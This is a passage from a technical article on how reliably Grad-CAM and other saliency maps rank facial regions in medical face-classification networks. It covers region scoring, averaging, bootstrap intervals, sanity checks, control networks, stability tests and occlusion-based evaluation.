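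A region's lift, the measure from the brain-tumour comparison, is its mean divided by the mean of the whole image. Multiplying every value in a map by the same number doesn't change the lift, so it is better suited to comparing the pattern of heat on different faces. It still doesn't measure how strong the evidence was.

Some researchers keep only the hottest pixels and count how many fall in each region, so the result depends on the cut-off. In one example from Borsukiewicz and colleagues, over 88% of the pixels above half the maximum heat were on the nose. A lower cut-off would have included thousands of pixels elsewhere on the face that had about a tenth of the maximum heat.

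### Borders, small regions and omissions

The nose and eyes meet at the bridge of the nose, so anyone ranking the regions has to decide which one includes it. Sümer and colleagues count the area between the eyes as nose, because clinical geneticists describe a wide or prominent nasal bridge as a feature of the nose. But their list of eye signs includes widely spaced eyes, which a network could well detect from the gap between them, and heat in that gap would count towards the nose. In the stroke study, the maps were hot between the eyebrows and on the upper nose, which could count as nose, forehead or eyes.

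Suppose the example in the table had left out 100 pixels between the eyes, with a mean heat of 0.24. Adding them to the nose lowers its mean from 0.60 to 0.48, and the nose drops from first place to last. Adding them to the eyes instead lowers the eyes' mean to 0.45, and the nose stays first. Totals are less sensitive here because adding these pixels to a region cannot reduce its total.

Grad-CAM cannot measure a region smaller than one of its cells separately from its surroundings. A cell 32 pixels wide covers 1,024 pixels, more than any region in the table. An eye's score is therefore a blend of the values of the nearest cells, and the eyebrow's score is a slightly different blend of mostly the same values. Which of the two ranks higher may depend on where the grid falls.

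In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) suggest enlarging test photographs, for example to 512 by 512 pixels, if the network accepts larger images. ResNet-50 would then produce a 16-by-16 grid, and an open eye would cover about four cells instead of 0.8, though it would still be little more than one cell high. The faces would also be larger than those the network was trained on, so the map might not show how it treats photographs of the usual size.

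A ranking also depends on which regions it leaves out. Sümer and colleagues leave out the ears, which most of their photographs don't show, and the forehead, which hair often covers in small children. They also leave out the hair and chin because each had only one prominent sign on their list. These reasons make sense if the aim is to compare the scores with known signs, but one of the three remaining regions will rank first even if most of the heat is on the hair.

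In *Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass*, Fuchs, Abdulnazar and colleagues (2026) measured where the heat lay in 51 test photographs for a network that received the full face, one of four in their system. They found that 61.1% of the heat lay outside the approximate outline of the face, and 48.1% lay in a strip along the edge of the picture. The cheeks held 9.2%, the temples 6.5% and the area around the eyes 5.5%. A paper that scored only these three regions by total heat could have reported that the cheeks mattered most.

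Because the facial regions differ in area, Fuchs and colleagues do not rank them. Any ranking should come with the share of heat outside all the ranked regions. Cropping the photographs to the face before training, as Wang and colleagues did in their stroke study, removes most of the background, but heat can still gather at the hairline or the edge of the crop.

### Averaging over faces

Researchers can score the regions on each face's map and average the scores, or average the maps and score the regions on the result. Both methods give the same mean scores when every face has the same fixed patches. The scores can differ when masks are fitted to each face, because even aligned faces don't match everywhere. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that a change of expression could move the mouth so far that heat at the edge of the lips in one photograph fell on the cheek in another.

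One remedy is to move every map onto a standard face before averaging. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of networks that recognise expressions, does this and combines the maps from five training runs into one heatmap per expression. In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar fit a three-dimensional model to each face and use it to transfer the results of occlusion to a standard frontal view. The model's points crowd together at the sides of this view, so adding up the transferred values makes the totals there too high. The nose stood out only after the researchers corrected for this.

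John and colleagues chose occlusion because Grad-CAM and similar methods mostly highlighted a large area in the centre of the face. When a Grad-CAM study ranks the nose first, this tendency may be part of the reason. John and colleagues also found that the main features of their average map were clear after 100 faces and that the map hardly changed after 1,000. They conclude that face networks consistently rely on a few features. But an average stabilises as more faces are added, however much the faces differ, so the result shows only that 100 faces were enough to estimate the average.

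Averaging the maps of several networks, as Wang and colleagues did for stroke, can hide differences between them. If two of their four networks produced maps that highlighted only the eyes and two produced maps that highlighted only the mouth, the average would show both regions at half strength, a pattern none of the four produced.

The average also leaves out the misclassified faces, which hides the networks' failures. In cross-validation, where each network classifies faces held back from its training, the four networks together recognised 76% of the stroke patients. At that rate, about 44 of the 185 patients would be missing from the average. Their faces may have lacked the blue tint, or the networks may have responded to something else in the photographs. The selection also makes the finding partly circular. If the networks diagnose stroke from a bluish centre, patients without one drop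 out of the average, and the remaining maps will agree. A doctor with a new patient doesn't know whether the network is right, so they can't tell whether the average applies.

The methods section of the stroke study does not state whether the average also included correctly classified controls. If it did, controls would have outnumbered patients by more than three to one.

Fuchs and colleagues made separate average maps for correct and incorrect answers in each group. Heat in the background was especially strong for people the system correctly classified as having normal muscle mass, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the heat is on the face. The average map for missed cases of low muscle mass is very weak evidence because it combines only two cases, though readers can see this limitation.

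Maps can also be averaged separately for each person. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* also uses only correctly classified images, but shows one map per driver. The area around the eyes was hot in every map. The ridge of the nose and the area around the mouth were also hot in several drivers whose drowsiness the network classified more accurately. Averaging all the drivers into one map would have blurred this difference.

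### Significance tests and dataset summaries

Sano, Shi and Kawabata (2024), in *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, averaged Grad-CAM maps from networks that predict how attractive, dominant, masculine or feminine a face looks to people. They tested whether the average heat at each pixel was greater than 0 and controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the pixels that pass.

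This is a weak test for Grad-CAM, whose values cannot be negative. A pixel with a little heat on every face will pass, even if it is among the coolest on the face. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the reported areas include the eyes, eyebrows, brow ridges, nose, mouth, chin and, for some ratings, the skin in general. To support a ranking, the test would have to compare regions with one another on the same faces.

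Two other features of the study limit what its maps can show. For each impression, the 200 pictures of men show only 40 men, each digitally reshaped into five versions, and the same is true of the pictures of women. The pictures therefore contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. The maps also came from networks that had trained on the same pictures. On those pictures the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was at least 0.97, but in cross-validation it averaged between 0.43 and 0.68, so the maps may partly show how the networks had memorised individual pictures.

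FaceX, the method of Sarridis and colleagues, summarises a whole dataset by scoring 19 regions, including hair, ears, glasses and background. Its score, called Intersection over Region, is the same mean heat that Sümer and colleagues use. FaceX averages each region's score only over the faces that have that region, so people without earrings don't lower the earring score. However, the scores for earrings and noses then describe different groups of people.

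To test the ranking, Sarridis and colleagues trained networks to classify gender or age on photographs chosen so that one visible feature, such as lipstick, went with the label 99% of the time. The region for that feature ranked first in 6 of 12 tests, and its average rank was 2.25. Its lowest rank was sixth, for glasses, behind regions that included the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The researchers suggest that the network had too few training photographs with glasses. Some heat from the glasses may also have spread to the regions around and behind them.

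When Sarridis and colleagues planted two features at once, the higher-ranked feature had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. They acknowledge that planting a feature does not guarantee that the network uses it. The second feature's low rank may therefore be correct, since a network that can predict the label from a smile gains little by also learning about a necklace, or it may be a fault of the ranking.

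### When the group ranking describes nobody

A region can come first on average without coming first on any face. Suppose a disease affects the eyes in half of 100 patients and the mouth in the other half, and the network picks up both:

| Region | Score in 50 patients | Score in the other 50 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Nose | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Mouth | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

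The nose ranks first for the group but second in each of the 100 patients. A clinician who looked for signs of the disease in the nose would miss the top-ranked region in every patient.

Real maps vary a good deal. Sarridis and colleagues show six individual maps from a network that had learned to recognise women by their lipstick. The lips came first in the summary, but the heat on the mouth was inconsistent from face to face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the nose's average share of the hottest 1% of pixels ranged from 18% to 25% across ten people, while its share ranged from 4% to 44% within the results for a single person. These networks identify people rather than diseases, so the figures may not carry over to medicine, but they are a reason not to assume that the map of one photograph is typical, even for that person.

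A paper should therefore report the spread of the scores as well as their averages. Sümer and colleagues do this with box plots, which show the median and the range of scores for the middle half of the faces. Reporting the share of faces on which each region ranks first also helps reveal the problem. In the example, that share is 50% for the eyes, 50% for the mouth and 0% for the nose.

Each region's rank needs an interval, which a bootstrap can provide. A program draws 100 patients at random from the 100 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It averages their scores for each region, ranks the regions, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a region's ranks form its interval. The program should draw patients rather than pictures and keep all of a patient's pictures together, because otherwise five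 versions of one face would count as five independent patients.

In the example, the nose would come first in about 87% of the repetitions, and its interval would run from first to second place. The intervals for the eyes and the mouth would run from first to third. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the nose would come first almost every time. The interval cannot replace the spread, because it measures how well the study has estimated the average and can be very narrow even when the ranking matches no individual patient.

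Regions that the data cannot separate should share a rank. To compare two regions, the program subtracts one region's average score from the other's in every repetition. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, the paper should report a tie. Data from more patients will break some ties, but cannot separate an eye from an eyebrow in the same grid cell. Even a statistically significant difference between them may come from the grid, so it is safer to merge them into one region before ranking.

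## Checking that the ranking depends on the trained model and is stable

A ranking can have narrow intervals and no ties and still be unrelated to the disease. In aligned photographs, the eyes, nose and mouth sit in nearly the same places on every face, with smoother skin around them, so any method that responds to contrast will mark them. An edge detector, which draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply, would outline every patient's eyes, nostrils and lips without using a neural network.

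The starting point of training can have the same effect. Medical collections are small, so many networks start from weights learned on other photographs, sometimes by recognising people. A network that starts this way probably has channels that respond to eyes and mouths before it is trained on any patients. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast scans, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image, the preprocessing or the network's built-in tendencies. Heat over the eyes and mouth is therefore an unsurprising result for a face.

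Researchers can test whether the ranking depends on the trained model by changing the network and checking whether the ranking changes. They also need to know that it does not change for trivial reasons, such as a different random start to training.

### Measuring agreement

Both kinds of test need a measure of how similar two maps or two rankings are. The usual one is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are n items without ties,

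ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. The items can be the pixels of two maps or the regions of two rankings.

With only three regions, two rankings can easily agree by chance. Eyes, nose and mouth have six possible orders. If all six are equally likely, a second ranking will match the first exactly one time in six, and ρ will be at least 0.5 half of the time. Five regions have 120 possible orders, so an exact match would be much less likely to happen by chance. In practice the orders are not equally likely. If Grad-CAM tends to put heat in the centre of the picture, as John and colleagues found on faces, two unrelated networks may both rank the nose first for that reason.

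Comparing whole maps only partly avoids this problem. A 224-by-224 map has 50,176 pixels, but if the software enlarged it from a 7-by-7 grid, all of them are computed from only 49 values.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

The evidence on these tests compares Grad-CAM with several methods that give each pixel its own value:

- Plain gradients are the gradients of the logit with respect to the pixels of the photograph.
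- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their maps.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the photograph, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
- Guided Backpropagation computes gradients backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each activation function on the way.

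*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks that a saliency method should pass before anyone uses it to explain a network. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new map with the original at each stage. If the two stay alike, the map does not depend on what the network learned.

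The second check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. The new network can only memorise which image has which label, so it does well on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. If its maps resemble those of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain the relationship between images and labels.

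Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed as the researchers randomised the weights, and they still highlighted most of each handwritten digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to make it sharper, also failed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the values when they compared maps. When they did, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The correlation stayed high when they removed the signs, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself.

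Grad-CAM passed, with two qualifications. Adebayo and colleagues ran the shuffled-label check only on small pictures of digits and clothes. Also, the Grad-CAM maps of a large photograph classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps of the two methods that failed, on one measure that compares the local structure of two pictures. This may be only because smooth blobs score high on that measure.

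A recent repetition on photographs of plants gives clearer numbers. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised a network that recognises crop diseases and compared its maps of 40 apple images:

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM: correlation with original | SmoothGrad: correlation with original |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the late blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
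| Also the middle blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Most of the Grad-CAM map depended on the final classifier. The SmoothGrad map mostly persisted until the randomisation reached earlier layers, although it had changed substantially in the 2018 shuffled-label check. Results therefore do not carry over reliably from one network to another. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the random weights are drawn. A group that ranks facial regions should run the checks on its own network and faces.

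### Why passing is weak evidence

A program could pass both checks perfectly while explaining nothing. It could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and colour the face with the output, so that changing a single weight would produce a completely different picture. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this, that maps of independent noise get almost ideal scores on the structural measure. This helps explain why noisy gradient maps do so well.

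Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes change little after randomisation, because the network itself may barely change. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, since ResNets have skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

Their other argument concerns strong activations. If part of an image strongly activates the early layers, it will probably still contribute a lot to the output after the later weights become random. For Grad-CAM, a short calculation gives the same result. Suppose that a network ends in pooling and one linear layer, and that someone replaces this layer's weights with independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The total in each cell then varies around zero with a standard deviation proportional to

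√(Σₖ Aₖ(i, j)²).

When the final layers are randomized many times, the average Grad-CAM map before rescaling is strongest where the last feature maps are most active, whatever the diagnosis. Each cell's average remains proportional to the activity there even after Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. If a pretrained network is most active at the eyes and mouth, random final layers will therefore highlight the eyes and mouth on average.

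Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight check can show whether randomising the weights affects a map at all, but should not be used to choose between methods that pass it. They point out that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the check, clearly beats several gradient methods on a test that blurs the highlighted patches and measures the drop in the output.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the checks confuse the effects of the method with those of the task. If a picture has a single centred object, the map for an untrained network may highlight it, and the map for a trained network may do the same because the object is the right thing to highlight. We then can't judge the method from the similarity of the two maps. Aligned photographs of faces are an extreme case of such pictures.

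To separate the two, they built pictures in which only part of what stood out determined the label. In one task, each picture put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The maps of an untrained network, and of a pretrained one that had not yet learned the task, covered both halves. After training, the maps covered only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check, so Yona and Greenfeld suggested that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats both original checks as necessary but not sufficient.

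### Comparing the ranking with control networks

The checks test a saliency method, but for a published ranking it is more useful to know whether the same order would have appeared without the disease. Researchers can find out by producing the ranking again from control networks, with the same test faces, region masks and averaging. Three controls cover the main alternatives:

- An untrained network of the same design shows what the architecture and the photographs produce by themselves. If the disease network started from pretrained weights, a second version should keep those weights and have a random final layer, with the maps averaged over many draws.
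- A shuffled-label network goes through exactly the same training, but with the diagnoses shuffled among the patients. All photographs of one person should keep the same label.
- An identity-recognition network learns to tell people apart and never receives a diagnosis. Its maps show which regions stand out when the task is simply to distinguish faces.

In this invented example, the scores are the regions' lifts:

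| Region | Disease network | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Nose | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Mouth | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The eyes score highest in the first column, but this does not show that they are the most important region for the disease, because the shuffled-label network gives the same order and the eyes score just as high for identity. The mouth ranks last, yet it is the only region that scores clearly higher in the disease network than in every control, so if training on the disease changed any region's score, it probably changed the mouth's.

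A ranking that matches the controls has no value as evidence, but it could still be correct. The eyes might carry both signs of the disease and information about identity, in which case highlighting them would be correct for both the disease network and the identity network.

The comparison needs several networks trained on shuffled labels, because the maps from any one network depend on the particular shuffle. With 19 such networks, the mouth's lift in the real network would exceed all the shuffled values only one time in 20 if the diagnoses had no connection with the faces. The test can't distinguish disease from artefacts such as camera differences, because shuffling breaks the label's links to both.

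Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) published a method of this kind, called OSCAR, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. It divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their mean heat and takes each block's median rank over the test images. It then compares the rankings of three networks: the one under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict a characteristic such as sex. If the tested network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex classifier's. OSCAR uses a partial correlation to control for the similarity that both share with the balanced network.

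Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to hair colour in celebrity photographs, to chest X-rays and to brain scans. The correlations were stable across training runs and varied with how strongly sex was associated with the label in the training data. The same calculation would work with an identity network in place of the sex classifier and facial regions in place of blocks.

### Testing whether the ranking is stable

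Stability is informative only if the ranking also differs from the controls, because an edge detector also gives the same picture every time. A ranking that differs from the controls should remain stable under changes unrelated to the disease.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared saliency maps across training runs and architectures. They trained ten versions of each of six pretrained architectures to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Excluding the two VGG networks, which mostly tracked image quality, the maps were usually similar within an architecture. They agreed only weakly between architectures, even when the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well.

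The similarity within an architecture may overstate the method's stability. The researchers kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a small network on top, so the ten versions shared the same feature maps. A medical group that retrains all the layers could see more variation. The weak agreement between architectures is consistent with the conflicting maps that Yang and colleagues found for Parkinson's disease. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) includes a review reporting that maps for chest X-rays also reproduced poorly across architectures, and it argues that a test of stability applies only to the combination of network and saliency method tested.

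If several architectures diagnose equally well but rank the regions differently, researchers need a reason to prefer one architecture before they claim that its top-ranked region is the most important. They can report a ranking for each architecture and claim only what all the rankings share.

The choice of saliency method can change the result even when the network and images stay the same. *endoExplain* (2026) examined a classifier that detects polyps, small growths in the bowel, using the 172 polyp images it scored at 0.90 or higher. The hottest point on the saliency map lay outside the polyp in 50.6% of these images with Grad-CAM, 62.2% with Grad-CAM++ (a variant that weights the gradients differently), 5.8% with HiResCAM, and 4.1% with Eigen-CAM.

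For HiResCAM and Grad-CAM to differ this much, the gradients must have varied from cell to cell at the layer used here. Eigen-CAM maps the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the logit, so it would highlight the same place for any diagnosis. Its success at finding polyps suggests that polyps stand out in the feature maps, but cannot show that the classifier's answer depended on them.

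Park and Wallraven (2021), in *Comparing Facial Expression Recognition in Humans and Machines*, trained 28 ResNet-50 networks, each to tell two expressions apart, and compared the networks' saliency maps with the places students clicked to uncover a blurred face. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of an image that best preserves the output when the rest is blurred, matched the clicks better than CAM or Grad-CAM. CAM and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly, as expected mathematically for a ResNet. The comparison with clicks measures how plausible the maps are, so it does not establish which map was faithful to the network.

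Agreement between methods can also mislead. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.96 or more with a method that multiplies each input value by its gradient, but one of its correlations with plain gradients was −0.35. The first two methods both multiply by the input, so their agreement counts as roughly one piece of evidence. Agreement between Grad-CAM and its close variants should be counted the same way. Comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion, which works quite differently, is more informative.

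If the maps for "disease" and "healthy" look alike, the ranking cannot explain why the network chose one over the other. *CASE* (2025) tested whether the maps from common saliency methods differ between classes and found no significant difference for most methods in most architectures. DenseNet was the exception, and remained so when the researchers retrained it five times. Ranking facial regions for both classes requires only one more gradient calculation.

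A stable ranking should stay the same when the photograph changes slightly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria in blood cells, corrupts its images and calculates the Spearman correlation between the saliency maps from before and after. For faces, a particularly useful test is to shift the crop by 16 pixels, which is half the width of a cell in a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid. If the eyebrow and the eye swap ranks, their order depended on where the grid fell. Slight changes in brightness and compression are also useful because they imitate differences between clinics' photographs.

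The researchers should record the network's output each time they alter the image. If a slight change in brightness moves the probability of disease from 0.9 to 0.4, the map ought to change too, because the network itself is unstable. Training can reduce such instability. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), networks trained on deliberately misleading images gave plain-gradient-style maps that were more stable under random noise, and smoothing the feature maps during training made them more stable still.

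### Pain in cats

*Explainable automated pain recognition in cats* (Feighelstein, Henze and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to compare Grad-CAM with a model whose inputs are named points on the face. The study used one picture of each of 84 cats at a veterinary hospital in Hannover. Half the cats had a high score on a standard pain scale and a medical reason for pain, and the other half had neither.

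One model, a ResNet-50, used the aligned pictures and classified about 64% of the cats correctly. The other, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), used the positions of 48 landmarks that people had marked on each face and classified 77% correctly. For the ResNet, the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM heat at the landmarks of each region. For the forest, they used a standard importance score, which measures how well the trees' splits on a landmark separate the two groups.

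They also trained both models again with only one region, and with one region hidden:

| Region | Grad-CAM heat (ears = 1) | Forest importance (ears = 1) | ResNet, region only | ResNet, region hidden | Forest, region only | Forest, region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.8% | 61.5% | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| Eyes | 3.48 | 1.17 | 52.5% | 59.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| Mouth and nose | 3.97 | 2.07 | 61.1% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 67.2% |

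Grad-CAM and the forest's importance scores rank the regions in the same order, with the mouth first and the ears last. Feighelstein and colleagues describe a "striking consistency" across their approaches. But two rankings of three regions would match by chance one time in six, and the scores agree less closely than the order does. The eyes had 88% as much Grad-CAM heat as the mouth but only 57% as much importance in the forest, where they scored little more than the ears.

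A ResNet retrained on the eyes alone was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and did worse than one retrained on the ears alone. Hiding one region at a time, however, gives the same order as Grad-CAM. The forest did almost as well with the eyes alone as with the mouth alone, although its importance scores rated the eyes far lower. The ResNets trained on ears and on eyes differed by 8.3 percentage points, or seven of the 84 cats, so the study is too small to determine the order of the regions ranked below the mouth.

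Even a perfect match would not prove that the Grad-CAM map was faithful, because the two models received different information and could legitimately have relied on different regions. The low heat on the ears has other possible causes. Ears vary a lot between breeds, which Feighelstein and colleagues think may have made them hard to use. They also lie near the edge of the picture, where Grad-CAM maps often show little heat. A shuffled-label network trained on the same cats would help distinguish these causes.

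### An impossibility theorem

Some saliency methods have a limit that no amount of stability testing can remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove it for methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores φⱼ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

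An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

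Under these conditions, nobody can reliably tell from a feature's score how the output responds to small changes in that feature. In the worst case, any test that uses only the score to distinguish between any two possible behaviours, such as an output that rises with redness and one that falls, has no better combination of sensitivity and specificity than random guessing.

Two models that each use only redness show why. The baseline redness is 0 and the patient's is 1. In model A, the output equals the redness. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 2 as redness increases to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when redness is 1. Completeness gives redness a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, yet slightly more redness would raise the output of A and lower that of B. The score depends on how the model behaves along the path from the baseline, which may have little to do with this patient.

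The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. In experiments on three collections of small images, Integrated Gradients and SHAP identified which pixels affected the output about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover, did about the same.

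The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM either. Grad-CAM has no baseline, and its scores do not add up to the required difference because it discards the negative ones. The experiments also did not include Grad-CAM.

In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, keeping the negative values would make the Grad-CAM map complete in one sense, with all-zero activations as the baseline. Because this last step is linear, the theorem's assumption about rich models fails, and the scores are correct for that step. But Grad-CAM offers no guarantee for the earlier layers, which turn the photograph into feature maps. So even though the theorem doesn't apply, Grad-CAM may still be unreliable for questions about the face itself, such as whether a different mouth would change the diagnosis.

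For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A facial region has far too many pixels to test every possible change, so researchers have to choose which alterations of the eyes or mouth to try.

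## Altering the face to test whether the top regions matter

If a ranking correctly puts the eyes first, changing the eyes should move the network's output more than changing the nose. To test this, researchers have to alter those regions in the photograph and run the network again. Randomising the network's weights shows only whether the map depends on training.

The simplest way is occlusion, which covers a region r and measures the change:

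Oᵣ = y(x) − y(x without r).

Here y(x) is the disease logit for the original photograph, and y(x without r) is the logit after covering the region. A positive value means the region supported the diagnosis, and a negative value means it counted against the diagnosis. If the network has separate logits for "disease" and "healthy", y should be the difference between them. Probabilities can make an effect look small. For example, if covering the eyes lowers the logit difference from 6 to 4, the probability of disease falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

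In *Deep-Emotion*, Minaee and Abdolrashidi (2019) moved a blank square across photographs of facial expressions. Their network misread a happy face when the square covered the mouth, and an angry face when it covered the eyes and eyebrows. They marked an area as important only if covering it made the answer wrong, so their map would not have shown an area that, when covered, cut the probability of the correct expression from 0.99 to 0.60. The important areas also varied between faces with the same expression. Among three frightened faces, the mouth mattered in all of them, but the forehead mattered in only one.

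Covering a cheek removes more of the picture than covering an eye, so covering larger regions tends to change the model's output more. Researchers should therefore compare occlusion scores with a region's total heat, not its mean. To test a claim about a small region, they can cover patches of the same size and shape elsewhere on the face and check whether the effect is smaller.

### Deletion and insertion curves

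*RISE* (2018) introduced two tests of a whole ordering. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, hottest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts from a blank picture and restores the hottest pixels first. The score is the area under the curve, which for deletion is

D = (1/S) Σₛ P(x without its s hottest pixels),

with s running from 1 to S, the number of steps. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

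The same calculation works with regions instead of pixels. Suppose a network gives a patient a 0.90 probability of disease, and covering the eyes, mouth, nose and cheeks in that order lowers it to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The deletion score is 0.275. If the reverse order gives 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10, its score is 0.525, so the first order is better because its score is lower. Four regions have 24 possible orders, but testing them all takes only 16 different pictures, so researchers can easily score every order and count how many beat the Grad-CAM ranking.

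The two tests can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts with images close to the original, while insertion starts with images far from it. Maps that highlight wide areas also score better on insertion, since they restore useful secondary details sooner. Grad-CAM often highlights broad areas of the face, which may partly explain a good insertion score. The stopping point matters too. Researchers usually continue until they have used every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

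### Why a grey patch misleads

A network trained on whole faces was not trained on faces with a grey rectangle in place of an eye. Its output may fall because the information in the eye is gone, or because the image is unusual. The output may also rise, since a patch over one eye makes a face asymmetrical, and a network that detects facial palsy could respond to that.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs of everyday objects with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. The pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had never encountered pictures like these.

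They also showed that a completely wrong ranking can pass the test. They used an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, and removed the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though those features had mattered, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative ones.

Less conspicuous fillings reduce the problem, but each one changes what the test measures:

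- **Blurring** removes spots, wrinkles and sharp edges but keeps the average colour. It cannot show whether a network relies on redness or on a blue tint.
- **Linear filling** replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Over a whole eye this produces a smooth patch of skin colour, which is still unlike any face in the training set.
- **Inpainting** uses a generative network to paint a new eye or mouth that fits the rest of the face. A generator trained on healthy people will tend to paint a healthy eye, so the test shows whether the diagnosis would survive if the eyes looked normal. However, the generator also uses the rest of the face, and might paint the sign back in.

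### Retraining without the region

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark around retraining, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains new networks on what remains and measures their accuracy. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that the map identified important pixels. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, but the comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

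Retraining introduces its own error, because the shape or position of the removed area can reveal the diagnosis. Suppose a map highlights the eyes for patients and the mouth for healthy people. After those regions are replaced with grey patches, a new network can learn the diagnosis from where the patch is. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score even though it may have been correct.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this leak can be large. They trained networks to classify small pictures of objects and animals from only the outlines of the removed areas, with none of the original pixels. With some saliency methods, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

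Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the removed area linearly so that it is hard to detect. Each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of one sixth for each direct neighbour and one twelfth for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. Adjacent missing pixels depend on each other's values, so a program solves their equations together.

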